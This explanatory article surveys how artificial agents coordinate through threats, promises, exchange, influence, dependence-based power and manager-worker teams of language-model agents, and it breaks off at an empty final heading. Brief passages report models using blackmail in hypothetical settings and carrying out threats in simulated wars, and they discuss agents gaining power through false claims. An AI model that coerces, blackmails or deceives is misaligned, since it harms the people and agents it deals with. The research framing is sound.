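# How artificial agents coordinate: power, exchange and influence

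## The coordination problem and three ways to solve it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses among possible actions to pursue a goal. Trading programs, warehouse robots and assistants that book meetings can all be agents. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each can affect what the others do or know. Computer scientists began studying these systems around 1980. The field's central problem has been coordination, which means getting agents to choose actions that fit together to produce a result, whether or not the agents share a goal.

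Many of today's agents are language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions and other software lets it use tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how such an agent repeats a cycle of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. They caution that words such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe what an agent's behaviour looks like and don't imply understanding or intent. The same is true of "promise", "threaten" and "believe".

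### Closed and open systems

The difficulty of coordinating agents depends on who controls them. The sociologist Schulz-Schaeffer (2005), in *From Conditional Commitments to Generalized Media*, calls a system closed when one designer or team controls every agent in it and the rules for their interaction. The designer can then build in coordination from the start. If one company programs all the robots in a building to keep to the right, they will never meet head-on. A system is open when the agents belong to different parties, or when they change their behaviour in unforeseen ways, for instance by learning. In an open system, all an agent knows about the others is what they communicate.

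Reid and colleagues divide the same range of systems into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. From conversations with firms in finance, insurance and online retail, they concluded that in mid-2026 few companies were deliberately connecting their agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent hands parts of a job to several others. Industry has therefore not yet adopted most of the open systems that theorists have written about for thirty years, although consumers' own agents have begun to use companies' services.

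### The deadlock

Suppose two robots from different companies meet in a warehouse aisle too narrow for them to pass each other. Each would drive forward if it knew the other would reverse, and reverse if it knew the other would drive forward. Neither can tell which action is better until it knows what the other will do, so both stand still.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons named this situation double contingency in 1951. Each party's outcome depends on its own choice and on the other's reaction, which itself depends on that choice. *The Communication of Meaning in Anticipatory Systems* (2009) reports that Parsons regarded game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, as a very sophisticated analysis of the problem. His own sociological solution relied on norms that people already share, which tell them roughly what to expect.

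Two robots from different makers may share no norms. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that interaction could start without them. One party takes a tentative first step, such as a friendly glance or a gift, and whatever the other does in reply narrows what both can expect next. In *Expectation-driven interaction*, Barber, Blanchard and colleagues turned this idea into a computational model in which agents exchange messages and choose each one based on the exchange so far. This explains how expectations might settle, but not how one agent could get another to do something it would rather not do.

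### Commitments that move another agent

Schulz-Schaeffer starts from the case with the fewest assumptions, in which two parties share only a language. They have no rules or shared norms, and nobody can control them from outside. Since A cannot set B's behaviour, it can make only its own behaviour predictable, which it does by binding itself.

A might announce that it will always reverse when it meets another robot. This ends the deadlock, but A now gives way every time, and B has no more reason than before to do anything A wants. A can instead make a conditional commitment, promising to do P if B does Q. This is enough when both want the combined result of P and Q. If both robots only want a rule about which side to keep to, "I will keep left if you do" solves the problem, provided B trusts A.

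Often B has no interest in doing Q, so A has to create one, and again it can only use its own future actions. It can promise that if B does Q, it will do something B wants or refrain from something B dislikes. A and B still have different goals, but both now want B to do Q.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, show that a conditional commitment can produce cooperation even where nobody lacks information. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, meaning a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating though all do better if all cooperate. Each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both already know this, so talking changes nothing. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other prefers to cooperate. An unconditional promise would not work,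 since the other player would still gain by defecting. Conditional commitments are harder to make than unconditional ones, because the agent must tie itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour than a single irreversible act.

According to Schulz-Schaeffer, such a commitment works only if three conditions are met. First, A needs the resources to make B better or worse off, and B needs the resources to do Q. Second, A must know enough about B's interests to pick something that matters to B. Third, B must trust A to do what it has committed to.

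One way is for A to threaten to harm B unless B obeys. If A doubts its strength, or thinks the matter not worth a fight, it can instead offer B some of its resources in return for some of B's. Neither helps much when coordination depends on B coming to see things as A does. A can then back its word with a stake by promising to bear the consequences if what it told B turns out to be false, for example by compensating B for the damage. The stake shows how firmly A believes its statement but not whether the statement is true, and Schulz-Schaeffer concedes that B is still exposed to both fraud and honest error. He extends the idea to moral convictions and affection, where A can demonstrate its sincerity only by acting on them.

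### A worked example

In the aisle example, suppose action Q is for robot B to reverse out and take the next aisle. Q saves B 4 minutes if the next aisle is clear and loses it 4 minutes if something blocks it. B estimates the chance of a clear aisle at 0.25, so the expected saving from Q is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 4 = −2 minutes, and B therefore stays where it is.

A threatens to stand still and hold B up for 3 minutes. If B believes A would do it with probability *p*, B expects to lose 3*p* minutes by refusing. Reversing loses B 2 minutes, so B reverses if *p* is above 2/3. If A instead promises B a gain of 3 minutes, for example by giving up its turn at the charging point, B weighs an expected gain of 3*p* against the loss of 2, and the threshold is again 2/3. A threat or promise worth less than 2 minutes would fail even if B were certain A would carry it out. *Implementing surrogate goals for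 safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes the same two tests, size and credibility, in a prompt for a language model that has to respond to threats. The prompt tells the model to maximise expected utility, ignore threats that are empty or too small, and give in to those that are credible and severe enough.

For A, the promise and the threat differ in when they take up time. A has to keep the promise if it works and B reverses, but has to carry out the threat, by standing in the aisle as well, only if it fails and B stays put. Suppose keeping the promise and carrying out the threat would each take A 3 minutes, and B is equally likely to comply with either. The threat then takes less of A's time on average if B complies more than half the time, and none if B always complies. An agent therefore has reason to prefer threats if it expects others to believe it.

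The threat and the promise also both tempt A to go back on its word. A gains nothing by standing still for three minutes once B has refused, or by giving up its turn at the charger once B has reversed. B can work this out, which is one reason *p* may fall below 2/3. Social scientists call the inability to make credible threats or promises a commitment problem, and Dafoe and colleagues treat it as a cause of failed cooperation separate from a lack of information.

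A third way is for A to tell B that the next aisle is clear. This changes the probability and leaves the payoffs as they are. If *q* is the chance of a clear aisle, Q is worth 8*q* − 4 to B, so a reason has to raise *q* from 0.25 to above 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the report must be more than three times as likely when the aisle is clear as when it is blocked. If A always reports a clear aisle truthfully, its report is strong enough only if it calls a blocked aisle clear less than a third of the time. B also knows that A wants it out of the way. If A would say the same thing whether or not the aisle is clear, the report carries no information and *q* stays at 0.25.

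A stake helps here. Suppose A promises to give B 3 minutes if the aisle turns out to be blocked. B then loses 1 minute instead of 4 if it is blocked, and Q is now worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. B will go even if it gives A's report no weight, as long as it is more than 8/9 sure of being compensated. The stake also makes the report more believable. A loses nothing if it has seen a clear aisle but loses 3 minutes if it is lying, so it has less reason to offer the stake when it is lying.

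### From single commitments to money, power and influence

Robots would get little done if they had to work out threats, offers and stakes afresh at every meeting, because each depends on the particular resources, interests and reputations of the two parties. Schulz-Schaeffer therefore turns to Parsons's theory of generalised symbolic media. A medium in this sense is a token that stands for a resource, works across many situations, and is backed by institutions that make it as good as the resource itself. Parsons counted four such media in society: money, power, influence and value-commitments.

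Money is the model for the rest. In barter, A must find somebody who has what A wants and also wants what A has. Money removes the need for this double coincidence by splitting the exchange into two trades, which can happen with different partners and at different times. It also gives unlike goods a common measure. Modern money has no use in itself. People accept it because they trust a third party, ultimately a central bank, so they need to trust each other less.

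Power is to force what money is to barter. Without some visible sign of A's strength, B can find out whether A's threat is serious only by testing it. If the threat is serious, B suffers the harm and A has to make an effort it had hoped to save. Ranks, offices and recognised rights to command let both sides compare their strength beforehand. Unlike money, power does not normally circulate, so obeying A does not give B power to use over C.

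Influence generalises persuasion by summing up many people's experiences of taking an agent's advice. A newcomer to a town relies on it when asking neighbours to recommend a dentist, as does a scientist who chooses which papers to read by their authors' names. Luhmann's list of media differs in including truth and love alongside money and power, but Schulz-Schaeffer treats truth and love, together with Parsons's value-commitments, as varieties of influence.

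One agent can get another to act through power, exchange or influence. Power relies on being able to make the other agent worse off or withhold what it needs. When power belongs to a role, so that others follow orders without a fresh threat, it is called authority. A penalty imposed after an agent breaks a rule is called a sanction. Exchange means giving the other agent something it values in return, with or without money. Influence means changing what the other agent believes or prefers.

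Schulz-Schaeffer also argues that the three arise differently. Traders who cannot find a direct match will accept a widely wanted good instead, and the most wanted good gradually becomes money. Reputations build up as people pass on their experiences. Power can grow in this way only to a limited extent, for instance when one party is more willing than its equals to use force. Usually someone sets it up, as a company's founders do when they attach rights and resources to posts. If he is right, a population of agents left to itself should develop exchange and influence sooner than authority.

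### Why engineers borrowed the theory

Thomas Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer proposed these media as a model for artificial agents in 1997. Their wider programme, socionics, paired sociologists with computer scientists and ran with German public funding from the end of the 1990s. Looking back in *Socionics*, Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer (2007) compare the idea to modelling Velcro on the burrs that stick to an animal's fur. Engineers who gave their programs autonomy had run into the question, familiar to sociologists, of how order is possible among intelligent parties that each decide in their own interest.

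Strict rules for every agent, the obvious solution, had two drawbacks. An electronic marketplace needs some unpredictable individual action, which tight control prevents. A system with strict rules can also still fail, because agents that all behave correctly can interfere with each other once there are enough of them.

Schulz-Schaeffer limits the model's scope because software agents face the full deadlock only in open systems. Closed systems had long contained things that looked like markets or laws, such as protocols in which agents bid for tasks. But a designer who controls every agent has no reason to build one that can cheat and then a mechanism to catch it. Even in open systems, he admits, agents cannot supply all the institutional backing themselves. An owner can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start a new one, so someone has to hold the owner responsible for the agent.

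*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) applies Parsons's scheme to language-model agents on the open internet. Money becomes small automatic payments between agents, power becomes binding mandates written into software, influence becomes reputation scores, and value-commitment becomes certificates of alignment with human values. Ruan examined the agents that people run with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, many of which meet on a social network of their own. In theory, Parsons's four media should flow between the parts of such a society along twelve pathways. Ruan found none of them working, although much of the technology, including payment systems, already existed. The count is one author's reading of public documents, and Ruan describes the mapping from Parsons as an interpretive heuristic that no observation could falsify. Still, the finding suggests that payment software and reputation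 scores are not yet media in Parsons's sense, because the institutions that would make agents rely on them are missing.

### Where the three overlap

The boundaries between power, exchange and influence are not always clear. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) class coercion as influence, alongside persuasion and deception. They define influence as any deliberate steering that works through the target's decision-making rather than by physical force, which includes threats. By that test an offer counts too, and they mention negotiation as a benign case. This broad usage has some justification, since a threat moves B only if B believes it. But it obscures the difference between giving B a reason to leave the aisle and threatening B. A reason changes what B thinks about the aisle, whereas a threat makes staying put worse for B without changing that opinion. Under the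 narrower definitions, coercion by threat is power.

Power can also be hard to distinguish from exchange. If A has let B use its charging point every day and now says it will stop unless B reverses, A is either threatening a loss or offering a favour in return for one, depending on what B was entitled to expect. Contracts combine power and exchange by design. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the parties to a legal contract submit themselves to punishment for breach, so the threat of punishment gives each party a reason to keep its side of the exchange.

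Reputation, a shared record or opinion of how an agent has behaved, is the hardest to classify. Schulz-Schaeffer puts it under influence because it makes advice believable. Dafoe and colleagues describe it as an asset that an agent puts up as collateral in a deal, so it also supports exchange. In the worked example, it supports both exchange and influence. A record of kept promises raises *p*, and a record of accurate reports gives A's word about the aisle more weight. A record of threats carried out would also raise *p*.

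### Claims of neglect

Schulz-Schaeffer treated power only briefly because he considered it "of little importance within multi-agent research". Yet he thought that means of securing compliance played a part in every multi-agent system, since an agent programmed to follow a rule cannot do otherwise. Researchers mostly did not acknowledge this. When some proposed making the rules explicit as "social laws", most of the field disliked the idea because it feared they would reduce the agents' autonomy. The field had neglected power over agents that are free to refuse, and Cristiano Castelfranchi had complained as early as 1990 that it was missing the subject.

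Two later research agendas cover all three mechanisms under other names. Dafoe and colleagues discuss coercion mainly as a danger, because the skills that make promises credible also make threats credible. They call for test environments that reveal how disposed an agent is to coerce others, and for decisions about how AI systems should behave regarding threats. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list coercion and extortion among the forms of conflict, and suggest exploring limits on agents' ability to commit themselves as one remedy. Both groups write more favourably about power when they discuss norms and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that punishment often sustains cooperation, and ask how mixed groups of humans and machines devise and enforce norms.

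On exchange, Dafoe and colleagues want languages in which agents can write commitments, algorithms for finding the best commitment to make, and bargaining protocols that agents can feasibly compute. They also ask whether contracts that need everyone's consent favour cooperation over coercion more than one-sided commitments do. Hammond and colleagues want to scale up peer incentivisation, in which agents learn to reward one another, to the most advanced models. On influence, Dafoe and colleagues want mechanisms that reward honesty and comparisons between reputation systems, while Hammond and colleagues call for work on truthful AI and on the design of what information agents receive.

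Neither agenda claims that one mechanism has had less attention than the others. Hammond and colleagues describe the risks of multi-agent systems as a whole as "systematically underappreciated and understudied". Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, are more specific. They compare today's language-model agents with the concepts of older multi-agent research and mark negotiation and reputation as absent, norms as not modelled, and mechanism design (the design of rules under which self-interested agents behave well) as rarely applied. Their criticism concerns exchange and influence as much as power. Both researchers work in the older field, and they did not count systems to reach these judgements.

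The closest recent counterpart to Schulz-Schaeffer's remark comes from Smith and colleagues, who wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no earlier attempt to study coercion between AI agents specifically. Other researchers, however, had already seen models use blackmail in hypothetical settings and carry out threats in simulated wars.

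## Power as dependence: who needs whom

In 1990, designers of multi-agent systems often gave all the agents one problem to solve together, which assumed cooperation rather than explaining it. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, complained that year that multi-agent research was missing social power. He started from what an agent cannot do alone. If it needs another agent to reach a goal, the other agent has power over it. Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, calls dependence and social power duals, meaning that they are the same relation seen from opposite sides.

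Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte and others in Rome developed the idea into a formal theory, and Jaime Sichman, then a doctoral student in Grenoble, implemented it in working programs. According to *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001), in this theory an autonomous agent deals with others because it depends on them, and it gets them to take on its goals by having power over them, so no agent has to be benevolent.

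### What it means to depend on another agent

The most basic kind of power in this theory involves no other agents. An agent has the power to reach a goal if it has the skills and resources to carry out a plan that achieves it. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), a later version of the theory, adds that the agent's chance of success must exceed a high threshold. *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason* (Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi, 2005) requires permission as well as skills and resources, so an agent that owns a printer and knows how to use it still lacks the power to print if the rules forbid it.

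Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, give a formula for dependence with four conditions. Agent *x* depends on agent *y* for an action if *x* has a goal, *x* cannot perform the action, *y* can, and *y*'s doing so would achieve the goal. None of the conditions involves beliefs, so *x* can depend on *y* without either agent knowing it. Carabelea and colleagues therefore say that *y* has power over *x* only when *x* believes it depends on *y*. They also derive power from roles, such as a coach's over a player.

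If *x* needs *y* but *y* needs nothing from *x*, the dependence is one-sided. If each needs the other for the same goal, it is mutual, and neither gains by failing to do its part. If they need each other for different goals, it is reciprocal, and they can trade, but one has to act first and trust the other to do its part afterwards.

An agent may also depend on several others at once. In an OR-dependence any one of them will do, while in an AND-dependence the agent needs them all.

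### Whom to approach and what to offer

In Sichman's program DEPINT, agents can join or leave at any time. Each newcomer announces its goals, actions and plans, and the others record them in a table. An agent picks the most important of its goals that the agents present could achieve, then the least demanding workable plan, and then a partner for any step it cannot do itself. It prefers a partner with the same goal, because such a partner has no reason to expect to be cheated. It also prefers one that can see the dependence from its own plans, because that partner needs no convincing. Its last choice is an agent that needs nothing in return.

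Sichman demonstrated this with a simulated research laboratory. One agent wanted to write an article but could not format it in LaTeX, a typesetting language. While it was alone in the system, it settled for a less important goal, writing a review, which it could do by itself. Two colleagues who knew LaTeX then joined. The agent asked each for help, and both refused because it had offered them nothing. A third colleague then joined who also knew LaTeX and wanted the same article written, but had no plan for writing it. The agent asked this colleague first, and the colleague agreed.

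These runs show that the method works as designed, but not that it works better than other methods. Sichman limited partnerships to two agents and did not handle competing proposals.

What an agent can demand depends on what it can offer. *Agent-Based Social Simulation with Coalitions in Social Reasoning* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 2001) describes an airline that wants to sell a route from Paris to Sydney but flies only as far as Lisbon. It needs a second airline to carry passengers from Lisbon to Hong Kong, and a third to take them on to Sydney. The second airline wants to sell a route from Lisbon to Moscow but lacks the leg from Paris to Moscow, which the first one flies, so they can trade. The third needs a flight from Buenos Aires to São Paulo, which the first cannot supply, so the first still has no partner for its last leg. The airlines trade only flights, so they face the usual problem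 of barter, which money would solve.

An agent that has something to offer must still make it conditional on what it wants in return. Miceli and Cesta imagine that John needs Carol to restart an email server, and that Carol needs a translation involving ancient Greek, which John knows. Restarting the server does not itself produce a translation, so John has to link the two by promising to translate if Carol restarts the server or threatening not to if she doesn't. Dependence thus gives agents something to offer or withhold in the conditional commitments that Schulz-Schaeffer describes, but it does not determine whether the other agent will believe them.

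### A second supplier

Suppose three robots from different companies share a warehouse.

| Robot | Goal | Action the goal needs | Action it can perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put a crate on a high shelf | Lift | Scan |
| B | Count its stock | Scan | Lift |
| C | Count its stock | Scan | Sweep |

A depends on B for lifting, while B and C both depend on A for scanning. A and B can trade, but C has nothing that A wants. Suppose getting the crate onto the shelf is worth 10 minutes of A's time, and scanning one of B's racks takes A 2 minutes. B can then demand up to five scanned racks for one lift, because A has no one else to lift the crate.

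If C's last entry were "Lift" instead of "Sweep", C could offer to lift the crate in return for one rack, and B could then ask for no more than one. B would have the same skills and goal as before, but it would have lost its power to set terms for A.

Miceli and Cesta's formula does not capture this loss. A still wants the crate on the shelf and cannot lift it, and B still can, so A depends on B as before. The change appears only when one considers A's suppliers together and finds an OR-dependence. If A needed both robots to lift the crate, B would have lost nothing to C, because either robot could block the job.

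*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* defines a score for an agent's negotiating potential that accounts for alternatives. The score adds up contributions from every partner that can help the agent and also needs its help. In the simplest case, each such partner adds 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of rivals who want something else from that partner and can offer something in return. In the original table, A and B score 1 each, and C scores 0. Once C can lift, A has two partners without rivals and scores 2, while B and C compete for A and score 1/2 each.

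The score still isn't a price, and it would not produce the limit of five racks. Sichman and Demazeau planned to measure degrees of dependence, for instance by the importance of the goal and the number of possible suppliers. They also wanted to account for agents that refuse because they are already committed elsewhere.

### Power belongs to a relation

*A theory on power in networks* (Bozzo and Franceschet, 2018) reports that the American sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that "X has power" is an empty statement unless we add over whom. In his account, B's power over A lies in A's dependence on B. That dependence grows with how much A cares about the goals B can help with, and shrinks as A finds other ways to reach them. In the warehouse, C's new skill changed only A's alternatives, and B lost power although nothing about B had changed.

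Pratto (2020) describes this relational view as the predominant one in research on power. Castelfranchi instead begins with what an agent can do alone, and only then asks who needs whom.

An agent could also gain power by changing either of Emerson's two quantities, without learning a new skill. It could make another agent want something that only it can provide, take away that agent's means of managing alone, or persuade that agent that rival suppliers are incompetent. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* lists these strategies and notes that they can work through beliefs, true or false, so an agent can use influence to gain power.

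### Powerful and central are different things

Four agents are arranged in a line, A–B–C–D, and each can trade only with its neighbours, one at a time. A can trade only with B, and D only with C. If A asks too much, B can turn to C, an alternative that bargaining theorists call an outside option. C can likewise turn from D to B. B and C therefore hold power over the agents at the ends. B would be stronger still in a line of three, A–B–C, where neither of its neighbours could trade with anyone else.

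In the line of four, B and C are also the most central agents, so the example does not separate power from centrality. Adding a fifth agent separates them. In the line A–B–C–D–E, the usual measures all make C the most central, but B and D hold the power because C can bargain only with them, while each of them can turn to an agent at the end of the line that has no other partner.

Bozzo and Franceschet express this in an equation. An agent's power is the sum, over its neighbours, of one divided by each neighbour's power, so weak neighbours make an agent strong. On the line of four the equation has no solution. A's power is 1 divided by B's, so A alone contributes an amount equal to B's whole power to the sum for B, and C's contribution then makes the two sides unequal. The remedy is to give each agent a little power of its own, by adding a small constant divided by the agent's power to its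 sum. A constant of 0.1 gives these values:

| Line | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0.45 | 4.51 | 0.45 | | |
| Four agents | 0.63 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.63 | |
| Five agents | 0.49 | 3.45 | 0.72 | 3.45 | 0.49 |

The scores depend on the choice of constant, but B's stays higher than C's in the line of five. Eigenvector centrality, in which well-connected neighbours raise an agent's score, ranks C first at 1, followed by B and D at 0.87.

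The equation accounts only for who can trade with whom, not for what the agents want or believe about one another, although the constant can vary between agents to represent other sources of power. It also applies only where one trade rules out another, as with gas that a country can sell only once. A program that can serve A and C at once therefore gains nothing by playing them off against each other, unless limited computing time or an exclusive contract forces it to choose.

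### Power as the ability to punish

Steven Brams wrote that "power is not much studied in game theory" (quoted in De Luca, 2023, *Power Relations in Game Theory*), although game theorists study how one party's actions affect another's choices. The main exception is a family of indices, beginning with Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's in 1954, that are useful for analysing votes and measure how much each player contributes to the coalitions it could join.

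De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, collects definitions that fit individual dealings better. The economist Samuel Bowles gave a sufficient condition in 1998. A has power over B if A can further its own interests by imposing sanctions on B, or threatening to, and B cannot do the same to A. (Bowles uses "sanction" for any cost imposed, whether or not B has broken a rule.)

Bowles's definition covers a case that Miceli and Cesta's formula misses. A robot that has no useful skill but can park in front of the charging point has power under this definition, although nobody needs an action that only that robot can perform. Sichman's looser wording, in which one agent depends on another if the other can help or stop it, would also include the robot.

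Bowles's condition, however, covers only one-sided power. In the original warehouse table, A and B can each hurt the other by refusing to trade, so neither meets the condition. Under dependence theory, each has power over the other, whether or not either would really refuse. B might not, since it would go without its stock count if it turned A away. A definition based on threats at least raises the question of when a threat is credible.

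De Luca separates potential power, the ability to make threats and promises, from actual power, the resulting change in the other party's behavior. He represents actual power as the weight one player gives to another's outcome. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 6. Suppose a player gives the other's outcome a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1 − *w*. If the other cooperates, cooperating scores −1 and defecting scores −6*w*, so the player cooperates when *w* exceeds 1/6. The threshold is the same if the other defects.

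The weight in De Luca's model can stand for either fear or affection. In the earlier paper, De Luca deliberately leaves aside where such preferences come from. The model therefore does not distinguish power from influence as they are defined here for artificial agents. A player is under power only if it fears a loss, and under influence if it has come to care about another's outcome.

### From tables to language models

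The models described so far do not involve language-model agents. Dependence networks remained in use after the 1990s for agents with explicit goals and actions. In *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation*, Bikakis and Caire (2020) used them to compute every coalition in which a group of agents could reach its goals, and illustrated the method with a robotics example. They also attached a degree of certainty to each dependence, because an agent may fail at a task it has accepted.

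A designer drawing such a network for language-model agents could fill in much of the actions column from the tools each agent can call. The goals would be harder to list, since an agent may receive its instructions privately and in ordinary language. Sichman's agents also know exactly what they can do and never lie about it, which can't be guaranteed for language-model agents. Sichman and Demazeau wanted to drop the assumption of honesty in later work, because an agent might gain power by falsely claiming a skill.

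## Authority by design: a manager agent and its workers

In most teams of language-model agents in use today, a manager agent divides a task, assigns the parts to worker agents, checks what they return and combines their results. Unlike the agents in a dependence network, the members of these teams don't choose whom to approach or what to offer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its Research tool this way. Its programming tool, Claude Code, also delegates subtasks to subagents, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). The manager has authority because the designer gave it that role. It normally doesn't need threats or sanctions, and it has nothing to trade with the workers because they have no goals of their own for which they need it.

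### From request to answer

Suppose a user asks how a planned merger would affect the buyer's profits. The manager first works out what it needs to know. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of financial research in which one worker researches news and regulation, another company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a third the effects on operations. The workers search at the same time and report only to the manager.

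The manager then compares their reports. If one worker puts the purchase price at $3 billion and another at $2.5 billion, the manager can send both back to check. Kim and colleagues gave each of three workers three steps per round and the manager up to five rounds before it had to write the answer. A diagram in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* shows that Anthropic's Research also has a subagent for citations.

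The manager sees only what its workers report, and each worker sees only its own part of the job, whereas an agent working alone would have everything it had read in one memory. Teams also cost more to run. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, they usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as a single agent for an equivalent task.

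### An old form of organisation

Researchers were building teams like this long before language models. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes nine ways to organise agents, which designers can combine.

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Agents form a tree, and those higher up direct those below | Failures and bottlenecks at the top |
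| Holarchy | Groups sit inside larger groups, each with some freedom in how it does its job | Performance is hard to predict |
| Coalition | Agents join forces for one goal, then disband | The benefit may not repay the cost of forming it |
| Team | Agents pursue a shared goal together | More communication |
| Congregation | Agents form lasting groups in which they can easily find partners | Groups may be too restrictive |
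| Society | Agents come and go under common rules | Agents need extra social skills |
| Federation | Members deal with outsiders through a go-between | The go-between becomes a bottleneck |
| Market | Agents compete through prices | Collusion and malicious behaviour |
| Matrix | One agent answers to several managers | Conflicting demands |

A manager with its workers is a two-level hierarchy. Horling and Lesser considered hierarchies effective for large tasks that divide naturally into parts, because each agent deals with few others and sees little irrelevant data. But the agent at the top can bring down the whole team if it fails, and it is overwhelmed if everyone below sends it raw data. Summaries reduce the load but may leave out something important. Extra layers also reduce the load. In one sensor network that Horling and Lesser describe, taller hierarchies left each agent with far less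 to compute, but their results were less accurate because the data went through more rounds of merging.

In some older systems, an overloaded agent would clone itself, give the clone some of its tasks, and merge with it or delete it when the extra help no longer justified the resources it used. Claude Research similarly runs several instances of the same model. Agents can also form a hierarchy by bidding for tasks, which lets each worker decide what to take on.

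### When a manager helps

Earlier comparisons of teams with single agents often gave them different prompts, tools or computing budgets. Kim and colleagues held these constant in an experiment they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program joined together without checking them
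- a manager with workers
- peers that debated in rounds
- a hybrid, with a manager and some messages between workers

They ran these five arrangements on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. The revised preprint, which covers the same 260, gives the results for each type of task:

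| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with a manager and workers | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

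The changes are relative, so the gain in financial analysis means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Independent agents achieved much of that gain without a manager, and debating peers came close to the managed team with a gain of 74.5%. Peers had the largest gains in web browsing (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). Across all six benchmarks, managed teams succeeded 46.3% of the time, single agents 46.6% and debating peers 47.7%.

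Agents working as peers do not always do so well. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs.

Kim and colleagues matched the number of tokens and say they also matched the number of steps, but their listed settings allow a single agent 10 steps and three managed workers up to 45 in total. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra searching.

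The Minecraft tasks show how a manager can make a task harder. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A manager assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages used up tokens that the agents needed for the task. Financial research suits a team better because workers can study news and filings separately. Anthropic likewise advises against using teams when agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work.

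### The 45% threshold

A single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted, the benefit of adding agents is roughly 0.040 − 0.236*z*, where *z* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The benefit falls to zero at *z* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, adding agents rarely helps, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still takes effort.

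The threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. Kim and colleagues, with good reason, call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. Each combination on those two benchmarks covered only 20 tasks. The model term that produces the threshold is statistically significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004), but not in a stricter one that accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). A single-agent success rate below 45% doesn't guarantee a gain either. Single agents did about equally well at financial analysis and command-line tasks, but adding a manager greatly improved performance on the first and reduced it on the second.

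The full model correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues held out for testing. When they tested three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web browsing, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three. Adding a manager raised their success rates from 45% to 48%, from 36% to 44% and from 34% to 48%. If the threshold holds for later models, managed teams will lose their advantage on any given task as single agents get better at it.

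### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra computation coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a manager with workers. A manager can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the answer, a check that independent agents lack.

Independent agents failed at 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for single agents and 53.7% for managed teams, so they did not give 17 times as many wrong answers. The spread of errors did more damage on tasks that a single agent handled well, and this finding held in the stricter analysis (p = 0.030).

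Managers helped most with errors in which agents lost track of something they had already established. The rate of such errors was 8.3% with a manager and 24.1% among independent agents. Letting workers also message one another, as in the hybrid design, raised the rate of misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures from 1.8% to 12.4%.

The manager didn't have to be the most capable member of the team. In web-browsing tests that paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, teams with a weak manager and strong workers always did slightly better than teams with a strong manager and weak workers: 42% against 37% for Claude, 23% against 18% for Gemini and 21% against 19% for GPT-5. With only 100 tasks in the test, each of these differences could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether developers could select or train models specifically to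 manage or to carry out work.

### Passing on permissions

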